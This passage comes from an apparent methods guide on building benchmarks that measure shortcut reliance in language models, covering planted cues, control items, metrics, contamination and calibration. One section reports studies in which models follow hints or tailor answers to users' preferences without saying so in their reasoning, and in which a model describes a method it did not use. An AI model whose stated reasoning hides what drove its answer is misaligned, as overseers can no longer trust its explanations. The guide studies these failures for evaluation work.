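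Lowering the strength λ makes "honestly" appear less often, but a review that contains the word still has a 40% chance of being a five-star review at any strength above zero. The word's absence rules out five stars only at λ = 1. BERT's gap in accuracy on Yelp fell from 27.0 points at λ = 1 to 8.5 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 0.6.

The table below gives the gaps at full strength for seven models, measured in macro F1. This score combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A2R, CR and AFR are training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. A2R and CR are designed to base each prediction only on the parts of a text that justify the label, while AFR gives extra weight to training examples that go against the common pattern.

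| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: single term | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 30.9 |
| Yelp: synonym | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| Yelp: category | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 28.9 |
| Yelp: register | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Yelp: author | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 36.2 | 21.6 | 31.6 |
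| Emotions: single term | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Emotions: synonym | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 44.8 |
| Emotions: category | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Emotions: register | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 18.5 | 49.0 |
| Emotions: author | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.2 | 42.6 |
| Beer: occurrence | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
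| Beer: correlation | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 21.2 | 22.2 |

No model was robust to every type of shortcut, and each had a gap of at least 34 points on some cue. The countries and cities had little effect on A2R, but writing style badly misled it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because A2R selects whole sentences to rely on, so it can discard the one sentence that names a place but not the style, which runs through the entire text.

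The larger Llama 2 model was not consistently more robust than the smaller one. With "honestly", its accuracy gap was far larger than the smaller model's on Yelp and much smaller on Go Emotions. Some of these differences may be due to chance. For Llama 2 7B with "honestly" on Go Emotions, Zhou and colleagues report a variance between training runs that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in the accuracy gap.

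An unaltered test set makes the gaps easier to interpret. BERT, trained on Yelp with the cue at full strength, scored 63.4% when "honestly" followed the same pattern as in training, 54.0% on the original reviews and 36.4% on the anti-test set, where the pattern was reversed. So about a third of the 27-point gap came from the cue raising the score, and the rest from the reversed cue lowering it.

All of these models were fine-tuned on the planted cue, so the results show how readily models learn a shortcut in training. They don't show whether a released model relies on one, because that model hasn't been trained to connect "honestly" with five stars. To compare models as released, builders can use cues that the models may have already learned, or plant a cue in the prompt's examples, as Tang and colleagues did with their triggers.

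Planting cues is still useful for studying training methods and comparing the cues' effects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training sentences had this cue, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on unaltered sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the cue. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%, but with a different cue, the prefix "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", it still scored 84.2%. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted cues in other tasks by making certain answer options correct more often and by adding passages related to the answer.

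Singh also varied the strength of a natural cue without changing any text, by selecting MultiNLI training pairs so that word overlap agreed with the label in a chosen share of them. With a share of 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs where overlap gives the right answer and 81.1% on a balanced set. With a share of 0%, it scored 17.1 points lower on those pairs than on the balanced set. Singh attributes this to the balanced set being easier. But a model can also learn the opposite rule if overlap never agrees with the label in training, and that would produce the same result. Any scale of cue strength should include a point where cue and label are unrelated, which for this cue would be a share of 50%.

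### Control items

Adding "and green is not red" to a hypothesis introduces a negation word, but it also makes the hypothesis longer and stranger and reduces the proportion of its words that it shares with the premise. A lower score could be due to any of these changes.

Naik and colleagues had good evidence that the negation word was not the main problem in their test. After they added "and false is not true", their models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, but not "contradiction". Naik and colleagues attribute this to the lower word overlap. A clause without a negation word, "and true is true", also caused most of the drop in accuracy by itself. But that clause both lengthens the text and makes it odd, so comparing the two clauses can't separate the effect of length from the effect of oddity.

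A fuller design gives every base item four different endings, each five words long:

| Ending added to the hypothesis | Relevant to the sentence? | Negation word? |
|---|---|---|
| "and that is the case" | yes | no |
| "and that is no lie" | yes | yes |
| "and green is a colour" | no | no |
| "and green is not red" | no | yes |

None of the endings should change the label. The two about green are true regardless of the premise. The other two only repeat that the hypothesis is true, so they are true exactly when it is.

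Four comparisons then separate the possible causes:

- **No ending against "and that is the case"** measures the effect of five extra words that fit the sentence.
- **"And that is the case" against "and green is a colour"** measures the effect of an irrelevant, odd clause at the same length.
- **"And green is a colour" against "and green is not red"** measures the effect of the negation word in an odd clause.
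- **"And that is the case" against "and that is no lie"** measures the effect of a negation word in a natural clause.

The first three differences add up to the total drop caused by "and green is not red". The fourth helps show whether the result is relevant to normal text. If negation lowers scores only when the clause is about colours, the test may be a poor measure of how a model handles negation in ordinary sentences.

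The comparisons are imperfect because "lie" is itself a negative word and "red" names a second colour. Using several wordings for each kind of ending makes it less likely that one odd word explains the result. Breaking accuracy down by correct label also helps, because opposite effects can partly cancel out in the total. If a negation word suggests "contradiction", it should lower accuracy on entailed and neutral items and raise it on contradictions.

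### Checking that the labels survive

Even a sound method can produce wrong labels, so people should check a random sample of the items. Naik and colleagues made antonym items by replacing a word with its opposite, assuming this would produce a contradiction. Three annotators checked 100 of these items, and at least two agreed with the label on only 86% of them. The figure for the arithmetic items was 91%. With a sample of 100, a result of 91% is consistent with a true rate between about 84% and 95%, so ruling out an error rate of a few per cent requires checking more items.

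Reviewers should label the altered and unaltered versions without being told the expected answer, and preferably without seeing both versions of the same item. Agreement on the unaltered items gives a baseline, because NLI labels are often debatable even before any alteration. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently got wrong, and found some ambiguity in all of them. For one item, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer. Builders can avoid much of this noise by starting from items on which many annotators agree.

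Trained reviewers are better for checking labels, while ordinary readers give a better idea of how hard the items are. Three linguists got 97% of a sample of HANS right, compared with 76% for crowd workers, so the labels were mostly sound but the sentences were easy to misread.

### Withholding part of the input

Hiding the question in a multiple-choice test can reveal unintended cues, as can hiding the premise in NLI. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses MNLI-hard, an existing subset of MultiNLI test items that leaves out those a simple model can label from the hypothesis alone. MNLI-hard is a good source of base items, although a builder's changes to them could introduce new cues.

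For multiple-choice questions, Balepur and colleagues' tool BenchMarker flags a shortcut only when a majority of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet pick the right option without being able to infer the hidden question. Another model judges whether their guesses at the question match the real one.

Checking the guesses can greatly reduce the number of questions flagged as having shortcuts. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% without seeing the question, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. When GPT-5 judged whether questions had shortcuts, it agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

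Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on 12 benchmarks. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of ten models, but removing questions with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places. Shortcuts of this kind may therefore affect overall rankings less than badly written questions do, though they matter more in a suite meant to isolate a particular cue.

Repairing items can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro added model-written wrong options to an older benchmark, MMLU, to make it harder. According to BenchMarker, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a supposedly wrong option that is actually right rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero" and one of the new "wrong" options is "does not change". MMLU-Pro+, which adds "both are correct" options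 to MMLU-Pro, can inherit such errors. Builders should repeat all their checks after every repair.

#### Training on the test set

Hiding part of the input shows what a model can already answer without it. It doesn't show what a model could learn from patterns in the test itself. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way for designers to find such patterns before they release a benchmark. They apply it to questions about images and videos:

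1. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts, without the images or videos.
3. Test it on the fifth part, and record how much probability it gives to each correct answer. Numerical answers get a score for how close they are.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got before training.

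The table shows the average scores before and after training. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use question templates, and their answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one. MMMU relies heavily on factual knowledge. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training on the test added almost nothing, so most of that success probably comes from what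 the model already knew rather than from patterns in the answers.

The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier on hand-picked features, which shows more directly which patterns matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the classifier's predictive power came from the average size for that type of object; dishwashers, for instance, hardly vary in size.

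Once designers know which questions are predictable, they can rewrite or remove them. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without video then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the difference between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left the difference at 12.4, which is good evidence that the choice of questions mattered. An automated procedure that repeatedly removes the most predictable questions and recalculates the scores raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7.

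The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because the remaining questions no longer test the same mix of abilities, Brown and colleagues release them as a separate benchmark.

The same method would work for a suite of shortcut tests, with the premise hidden instead of the image. It could also detect test sets where the cue always misleads, such as the 620 clips with misleading words in MR-Bench, because a text-only model trained on some of the clips could learn to reverse its answers on the rest.

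The procedure needs to change so that all versions of a base item go in the same part. Otherwise the model can train on one version and recognise another that has the same label.

### Items that models have already seen

HANS and MultiNLI have been public for years, so their items may be in the training data of current models. Madaan and colleagues looked for items from both in data used to train two Llama-style models. They measured how much of each test item consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training data (tokens are words or parts of words). Then they checked whether the models did better on the full test than on the items without such matches.

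Madaan and colleagues found almost no matches for HANS. Large parts of MultiNLI matched, but this did not raise the scores. They suspect that the matches come from the premises, which were taken from public texts. A model that has read a premise has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label.

This is only partly reassuring. The smaller of the two models did no better than chance on HANS and MultiNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect. Many HANS sentences are also shorter than eight words, which makes matches less likely. And a model can benefit from training on items that are only similar to the test items, as most of McCoy and colleagues' models did with HANS-like items, but a search for matching text would miss this.

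BenchMarker checks whether a test question is already online by searching the web for the question and its correct answer. Of the questions it sampled, it found 47% of those from TruthfulQA and 45% of those from MMLU. On MMLU, models averaged 85% on the questions it found and 75% on the others. But questions that circulate online may also be easier, and on several other benchmarks models scored higher on the questions it didn't find. The search misses many questions that human annotators can find, so failing to find a question is weak evidence that it is new.

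The best remedy is to hold some items back. A builder can write twice as many as needed, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other private. The two halves should be equally difficult, so if a model does clearly better on the published half, it has probably been exposed to those items. With templates and added clauses, the builder should hold back whole patterns as well as individual items. Naik and colleagues trained one model on items ending in "and false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on test items with that ending, but 49.0% on items ending in "and green is not red". Private items would not have revealed this drop if they had all used the ending from training.

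Held-back items also become less useful over time, because every test of a model hosted by another company sends the items to that company. Template items are easy to replace, since a builder can write new patterns and fill them with new words. Replacing MultiNLI items takes more work, because each new premise needs hypotheses and labels that people have checked, and ideally comes from a text published after the models' training data ends. When one set replaces another, running both on the same models keeps the results comparable.

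## Choosing what to measure

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that always gives the answer the cue suggests. Prompted without examples, Llama 2 13B got 52.9% of the subsequence items in Shortcut Suite right, about what it would get by guessing between two labels. It scored 99.7% where the premise entails the hypothesis and 6.0% where it doesn't, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

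### Accuracy by label

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for each correct label:

accuracy for label *l* = correct answers on items labelled *l* / all items labelled *l*

*Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of these figures over all *n* labels. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that it does not depend on how common each label is and that its chance level is always 1/*n*. Ordinary accuracy does depend on how common each label is. On the 620 video clips with misleading words that Wang and colleagues collected, always answering "negative" gives an ordinary accuracy of 61.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

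Balanced accuracy can't replace the separate figures, though. The labels in Shortcut Suite are equally common, so Llama 2 13B's balanced accuracy is also 52.9%.

The model's preference for "entailment" may come from the shared words or from a tendency to favour that label regardless of the text. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B and ChatGLM3-6B chose "entailment" too often even on the balanced base set, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B leaned towards "neutral". Such *label bias* is common. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports substantial bias in ten models across 279 classification tasks, even with solved examples in the prompt.

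The base set allows a rough check on the role of label bias. Llama 2 13B scored 54.3% there, and entailment items can account for at most 33.3 points of that, so at least 21% of its answers correctly used one of the other two labels. It therefore answered "entailment" on at most 79% of the base set, compared with about 97% of the subsequence items. Label bias alone doesn't explain that rise, although the simpler HANS sentences might contribute to it.

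The check does not help with ChatGLM3-6B when the prompt includes examples. The model scored 100% on aligned items and 0% on conflicting ones for all three kinds of overlap, but it scored 35.6% on the base set, which is about what it would get by answering "entailment" to every item. Its shortcut gap of 100 points, the largest possible, may therefore have nothing to do with overlap.

### The size of a gap

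Label bias can inflate a shortcut gap, whether the benchmark compares aligned with conflicting items or base with altered ones. A weak model can hide a gap, because a model that only guesses has no accuracy above chance to lose. Which model appears to lose more can also depend on the scale. Without examples in the prompt, negation clauses lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 56.7% to 39.8%. GPT-4 lost almost twice as many percentage points (31.3 against 16.9). But guessing scores 33.3%, and GPT-4 lost 60% of its accuracy above that level, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 72%. The loss in points measures how many more answers are wrong, and the loss above chance measures how much of the model's apparent skill disappeared. Readers can calculate either one if both scores are published.

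The base score may depend on shortcuts too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* argues that the baseline for NLI should be the score of a model that sees only the hypothesis (61.6% on SNLI), and that any accuracy between 33.3% and that level probably reflects spurious cues. This seems too strict, because a model that reasons properly will also get many of the items right that the hypothesis-only model does. Still, adding a clause might lower a score partly by disturbing another cue the model was using.

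#### Three labels against two

Yuan and colleagues report that Gemini-Pro fell 29 points, from 76.2% on Standard to 47.2% on the conflicting constituent items, and they call the lower score "worse than random guessing at 50%". The two scores aren't directly comparable, because HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed". A model that recognises entailment perfectly but can't tell the other two labels apart would score about 67% on Standard and 100% on HANS.

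The chance level is also wrong for this comparison. In the prompt that Yuan and colleagues print, the model must choose one of three labels, two of which count as "not entailed". A model choosing at random would therefore get 33% of aligned items right and 67% of conflicting ones. Those two figures average 50%, but Gemini-Pro's 47.2% covers only conflicting items, so it is about 20 points below chance.

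A builder who has kept the models' raw answers can also merge the neutral and contradiction labels on MultiNLI, as on HANS, and then compare balanced accuracies. The sentences would still differ, because MultiNLI draws on ten genres and HANS is built from templates. It is better to compare the aligned and conflicting items within HANS, where Gemini-Pro's gap is 30.7 points.

### Counting answers that move towards the cue

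A cue can affect a model's answers even when the accuracy gap is zero. For example, if a negation clause changes 200 answers from "entailment" or "neutral" to "contradiction", making 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same.

Where each base item has an altered version, a *flip rate* detects such changes. It uses only the items where the model did not already choose the label that the cue suggests:

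flip rate = items that switch to the cue's label / items whose base answer was another label

Some answers will switch for other reasons, so the *net flip rate* subtracts the rate of the same switches after a control clause, such as "and green is a colour".

Other studies count only some of the switches. *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and counts the cases where the model adopts that answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. This measure leaves out cases where a hint helps. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts answers that are right with a hint and wrong once it is removed, so it leaves out cases where a hint does harm. A flip rate over all pairs covers both kinds of case but doesn't show whether the changes are for the better, so it should appear alongside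 accuracy.

HANS items have no unaltered versions, so a flip rate can't be calculated for them. An alternative is the "shortcut rate" in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), which is how often a model gives the answer a cue predicts on items where that answer is wrong. With two labels, this is the error rate on those items, but with three or more, it separates mistakes that fit the shortcut from other mistakes.

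### The weakest type

An average over shortcut types can hide a serious weakness. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) measures the relative drop in question-answering models' accuracy on data where a given shortcut doesn't apply. For one ELECTRA model, the drops for five shortcuts ranged from 0.2% to 11.0% and averaged 3.6%.

*Worst-type accuracy* is the lowest score over all the types. If some types have two labels and others three, each score needs rescaling first, so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

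rescaled score = (balanced accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

worst-type accuracy = the lowest rescaled score over all types

Rescaling can change which type is worst. Gemini-Pro's lowest balanced accuracy without examples was 53.1%, on the negation set, compared with 62.6% on the constituent set. But the negation set has three labels and the constituent set has two, so the rescaled scores are 0.30 for negation and 0.25 for constituent.

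The measure ignores every type except the worst, so a model with one weakness can score the same as a model with six. Scores also tend to fall as a suite adds types, because each new type is another chance of a low score. So scores are comparable only between models given the same tests.

### Shortcut Suite's scores for explanations

A model can give the right answer even when its reasoning is wrong. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the premise is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The managers introduced the bankers". The model misreads the premise and concludes in its analysis that the hypothesis is true, but then answers "neutral", which counts as correct when "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged.

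Accuracy misses such cases, so explanations are worth scoring too. The table defines the suite's three explanation scores and its confidence score.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Semantic fidelity | cosine similarity between BERT embeddings of the prompt and of the model's output (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text) |
| Internal consistency | 0 if an NLI model gives any two steps a contradiction probability above 1/3, otherwise 1; the final answer counts as a step, and the score is the average over responses |
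| Explanation quality | 0.5 × semantic fidelity + 0.5 × internal consistency |
| Confidence | the percentage a model states when the prompt asks how certain it is |

**Semantic fidelity** varies little, from 83.2% to 93.3% across eight models and ten columns of results. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest score on the negation set, where it got only 51.5% of the answers right. An output that copied the prompt would score 100%, so a model can score well by repeating the prompt even when its reasoning is unsound.

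**Internal consistency** varies much more, from 4.1% to 69.2%, so it accounts for most of the differences in explanation quality. But it penalises long explanations. An explanation with *N* steps contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and a single flagged pair reduces its score to zero. If the NLI model wrongly flags a fraction *q* of pairs, independently of each other, a flawless explanation passes with probability

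(1 − *q*)^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

At a false alarm rate of 5% per pair of steps, an explanation with five steps passes 60% of the time and one with eight steps only 24%. These figures are only a guide, because the NLI model's errors won't be independent. The low threshold makes false alarms more likely, since a pair fails even if the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 35% and "neutral" 60%.

Some sound explanations also have to include statements that disagree. To explain why "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer", the model being tested will usually restate both sentences, and the NLI model may treat them as a contradiction. The published scores fit this account. On the lexical overlap items, the eight models' average accuracy was about the same whether the hypothesis followed (75.3%) or not (73.6%), but their average consistency was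 37.6% when it followed and 13.4% when it did not. GPT-4 got every non-entailed item right but scored 11.3% for consistency.

**Explanation quality** has the same problems. Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are generally worse on datasets with shortcuts, and 36 of the 48 scores on conflicting or altered items are lower than the same model's score on Standard. But GPT-4's explanation quality was higher on the negation set than on Standard (72.9 against 62.9), even though its accuracy was lower (58.3% against 81.3%). They also observe that more accurate models typically explain better. The correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and explanation quality across the eight models on Standard gives this some support, but Llama 2 13B outscored GPT-4 on explanations (65.9 against 62.9) with accuracy 25 points lower.

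The printed results also contain mistakes. Llama 2 70B has an explanation quality of 126.8 on the aligned subsequence items, but this measure is an average of two percentages and can't exceed 100. The printed figure is the sum of the two scores (90.1 and 36.7), and their average is 63.4. The error appears in both the conference paper and the preprint by Yuan and colleagues. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro have the same four consistency scores on the subsequence and constituent items (30.5, 25.7, 36.6 and 26.1), which is probably a copying error. The text also attributes a fall in consistency from 41.5% to 13.5% to Llama 2 70B, but in the table those figures belong to the 13B model. A script that checks ranges and looks for repeated values would catch the first two mistakes.

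In the open review, Lituiev mainly objects that nobody checked the scores against human judgement. The paper gives no scored examples of good and bad explanations and reports no correlation with human ratings. Yet it takes consistency scores below 50% as a sign that more than half of the responses contradict themselves.

To check, a builder could ask two people to read a few hundred explanations and mark whether any steps contradict each other and whether the reasoning supports the answer. The sample should cover every shortcut type and both correct labels, because the lexical overlap results suggest that false alarms are much more common on some items than on others. Until someone does this, the explanation scores shouldn't be used to compare models.

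### Confidence and calibration

Yuan and colleagues found that models rarely gave a confidence below 60% and that their accuracy was often much lower than their confidence, especially on datasets with shortcuts. They infer that the models have "heightened confidence" in the shortcuts. But if a model's confidence is always 85%, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy still grows whenever its accuracy falls.

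A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Lituiev asks for plots of accuracy against confidence. To make them useful for studying shortcuts, a builder can proceed as follows:

1. Separate the answers by shortcut type, and within each type separate aligned from conflicting items, or base from altered ones.
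2. Group the answers by stated confidence. Models often use only a few round numbers, which can serve as the groups.
3. For each group, plot average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, and show how many answers the group contains.
4. Draw the diagonal where the two are equal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

Separating aligned items from conflicting ones matters most. If a model had Llama 2 13B's subsequence scores and always stated 53% confidence, it would look perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence would be far too low on aligned items and far too high on conflicting ones.

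*Expected calibration error* reduces each plot to one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

AUROC measures how well a user could spot mistakes from the model's confidence, which this number doesn't show. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. If AUROC is high on base items but close to 0.5 on conflicting ones, the model's confidence is of little use for spotting errors on items where the cue points to the wrong answer.

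Lituiev also points out that the paper covers only the confidence that models state in words, not the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. The two can differ, so it is worth recording both where the provider makes the probabilities available.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cue

The cue a model used sometimes appears in its reasoning, as in Gemini-Pro's analysis of the sentences about the manager and the professor. When it does, reading the reasoning is an easy way to find the shortcut.

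Most recent evidence comes from tests in which researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for *sycophancy* hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so testers should read the reasoning where they can.

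The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method used to check. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 responses. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 69.7%. For sycophancy hints, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%, mainly because Claude counted only responses whose reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, not those that just mentioned it. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

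Models are less likely to mention a cue in their reasoning when they have to infer it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. All 15 models more often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the preference was stated plainly. Part of this difference remained when the researchers compared cues that models had rated as about equally clear. The word overlap in a HANS item is never stated, so models may mention that kind of cue even less often, though the researchers didn't test this.

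Gema and colleagues also define a rate that is useful for comparing models:

unrecorded use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

The denominator for unrecorded use is all usable items with a cue, including those where the model ignored it. A model that rarely follows cues therefore has a low rate, even if it seldom records following them. For example, two OLMo models seldom recorded their decisions when the preferences came from a tool such as an email search, but their unrecorded use was low because they also seldom followed those preferences.

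If a benchmark only counts how often explanations mention the cues that affected the answer, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore also count mentions of words that had no effect. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into NLI pairs and other questions. In one case, which asked whether a man was outdoors, adding "greyish" before "building" moved Qwen2.5-72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", and its explanation didn't mention the word. Their score is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so a model gets no credit for repeating everything.

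That correlation depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that changed the answer and 20% of those that didn't. The correlation is 0.60 if the two kinds of word are equally common, but only 0.15 if there are 100 words that didn't change the answer for every one that did. Siegel and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this dependence by combining the two percentages across prompts that ask for shorter or longer explanations. A builder with a single prompt can report both percentages. Among 75 models, the larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations by all their measures, though the tasks included little incentive to conceal anything.

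Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue isn't necessarily unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation has to leave things out, and that tests with hints wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. When they took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, so the text had influenced the answer. They also found that for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled explanations mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%.

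The repeated sampling is weaker evidence than it looks. If each explanation has a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, a set of 16 has a 90% chance of including at least one mention, but someone who reads a single explanation will usually see none. More samples also made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. The argument about incompleteness is sound, but the omission is still a problem for detecting shortcuts, because the tester needs to know about the cue.

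Some shortcuts may leave no trace in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite an analysis of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The paper argues that detecting such cases requires examining a model's internal workings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that reasoning can also leave out important parts of a decision on more varied prompts, without planted cues.

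A suite should therefore measure reliance on a cue by changing the cue and checking whether the answers change. Its builders can then use the model's written reasoning to estimate how often a reader would have noticed that reliance. Before scoring the reasoning, they need to decide what counts as acknowledging each cue. For word overlap, the model might have to give the shared words as a reason for its answer, since quoting both sentences would be too easy a standard.

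### A minimal set

Six measures cover most of what a suite needs to report for each model and prompt setting, before anyone combines them into a ranking.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by label | Does the model favour one answer? | results split by correct label, for the base set and every type |
| Shortcut gap | How much accuracy does the model lose when the cue no longer helps? | aligned and conflicting items, or base and altered ones |
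| Net flip rate | Does the cue itself draw answers towards its label? | paired items and a control clause |
| Worst-type accuracy | How well does the model do on its weakest type? | the same types for every model |
| Calibration by type | Does the model's confidence warn of mistakes caused by the cue? | a stated confidence or answer probabilities |
| Unrecorded use | How often does the model follow the cue without its reasoning showing this? | written reasoning and a judge checked against people |

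The first four measures need only the models' answers, so a small project can start with them. For every response, the builder should save the item, its version, the correct label, the label the cue suggests and the exact answer. On HANS items, this means saving "neutral" or "contradiction" rather than just "not entailed", because a table of accuracies won't show later which one the model chose.

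## Choosing prompt settings and wordings

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can change how a model reaches its answer. This request for reasoning creates a new *prompt setting*, which needs its own scores because readers may want to know whether reasoning makes a model rely less on a shortcut. Replacing "Does the hypothesis follow?" with "Is the hypothesis implied?" should make no difference, so it only changes the *prompt wording* within a setting. For each setting, a suite should average scores over several wordings and report how much the scores vary.

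Some changes are harder to classify as settings or wordings. The number of solved examples in a prompt is part of the setting, but the choice of examples is closer to a wording, so it is worth trying several selections. "Reply with the label only" is part of the setting because it stops an ordinary model from writing out its reasoning. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare two entities, tests several paraphrases of each question and also asks for the smaller of the two instead of the larger. Only the paraphrases are wordings, because asking for the smaller one reverses the correct answer and can turn an aligned item into a conflicting one.

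In a shortcut suite, prompt wordings should differ only in the instructions around the item. Paraphrasing the premise could remove the shortcut cue, which is the words the premise shares with the hypothesis.

Shortcut Suite compares several prompt settings but reports scores for only one zero-shot wording. Yuan and colleagues evidently tried others, since their few-shot prompts extend "the best-performing zero-shot prompt". Without those scores, readers can't tell whether a three-point difference between two settings is larger than the difference between two wordings of the same prompt.

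### What the settings changed in Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues conclude from the four settings that written reasoning "notably reduces shortcut reliance" and that few-shot prompts generally do worse than zero-shot ones. Their other main conclusion, about model size, is a matter of comparing models fairly. The table averages their results over the eight models. Accuracy on the overlap sets is balanced accuracy, and the gaps are between aligned and conflicting items.

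| Measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot with reasoning | Few-shot with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Lexical overlap: accuracy | 72.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Lexical overlap: gap | 9.7 | 36.3 | 1.6 | 27.2 |
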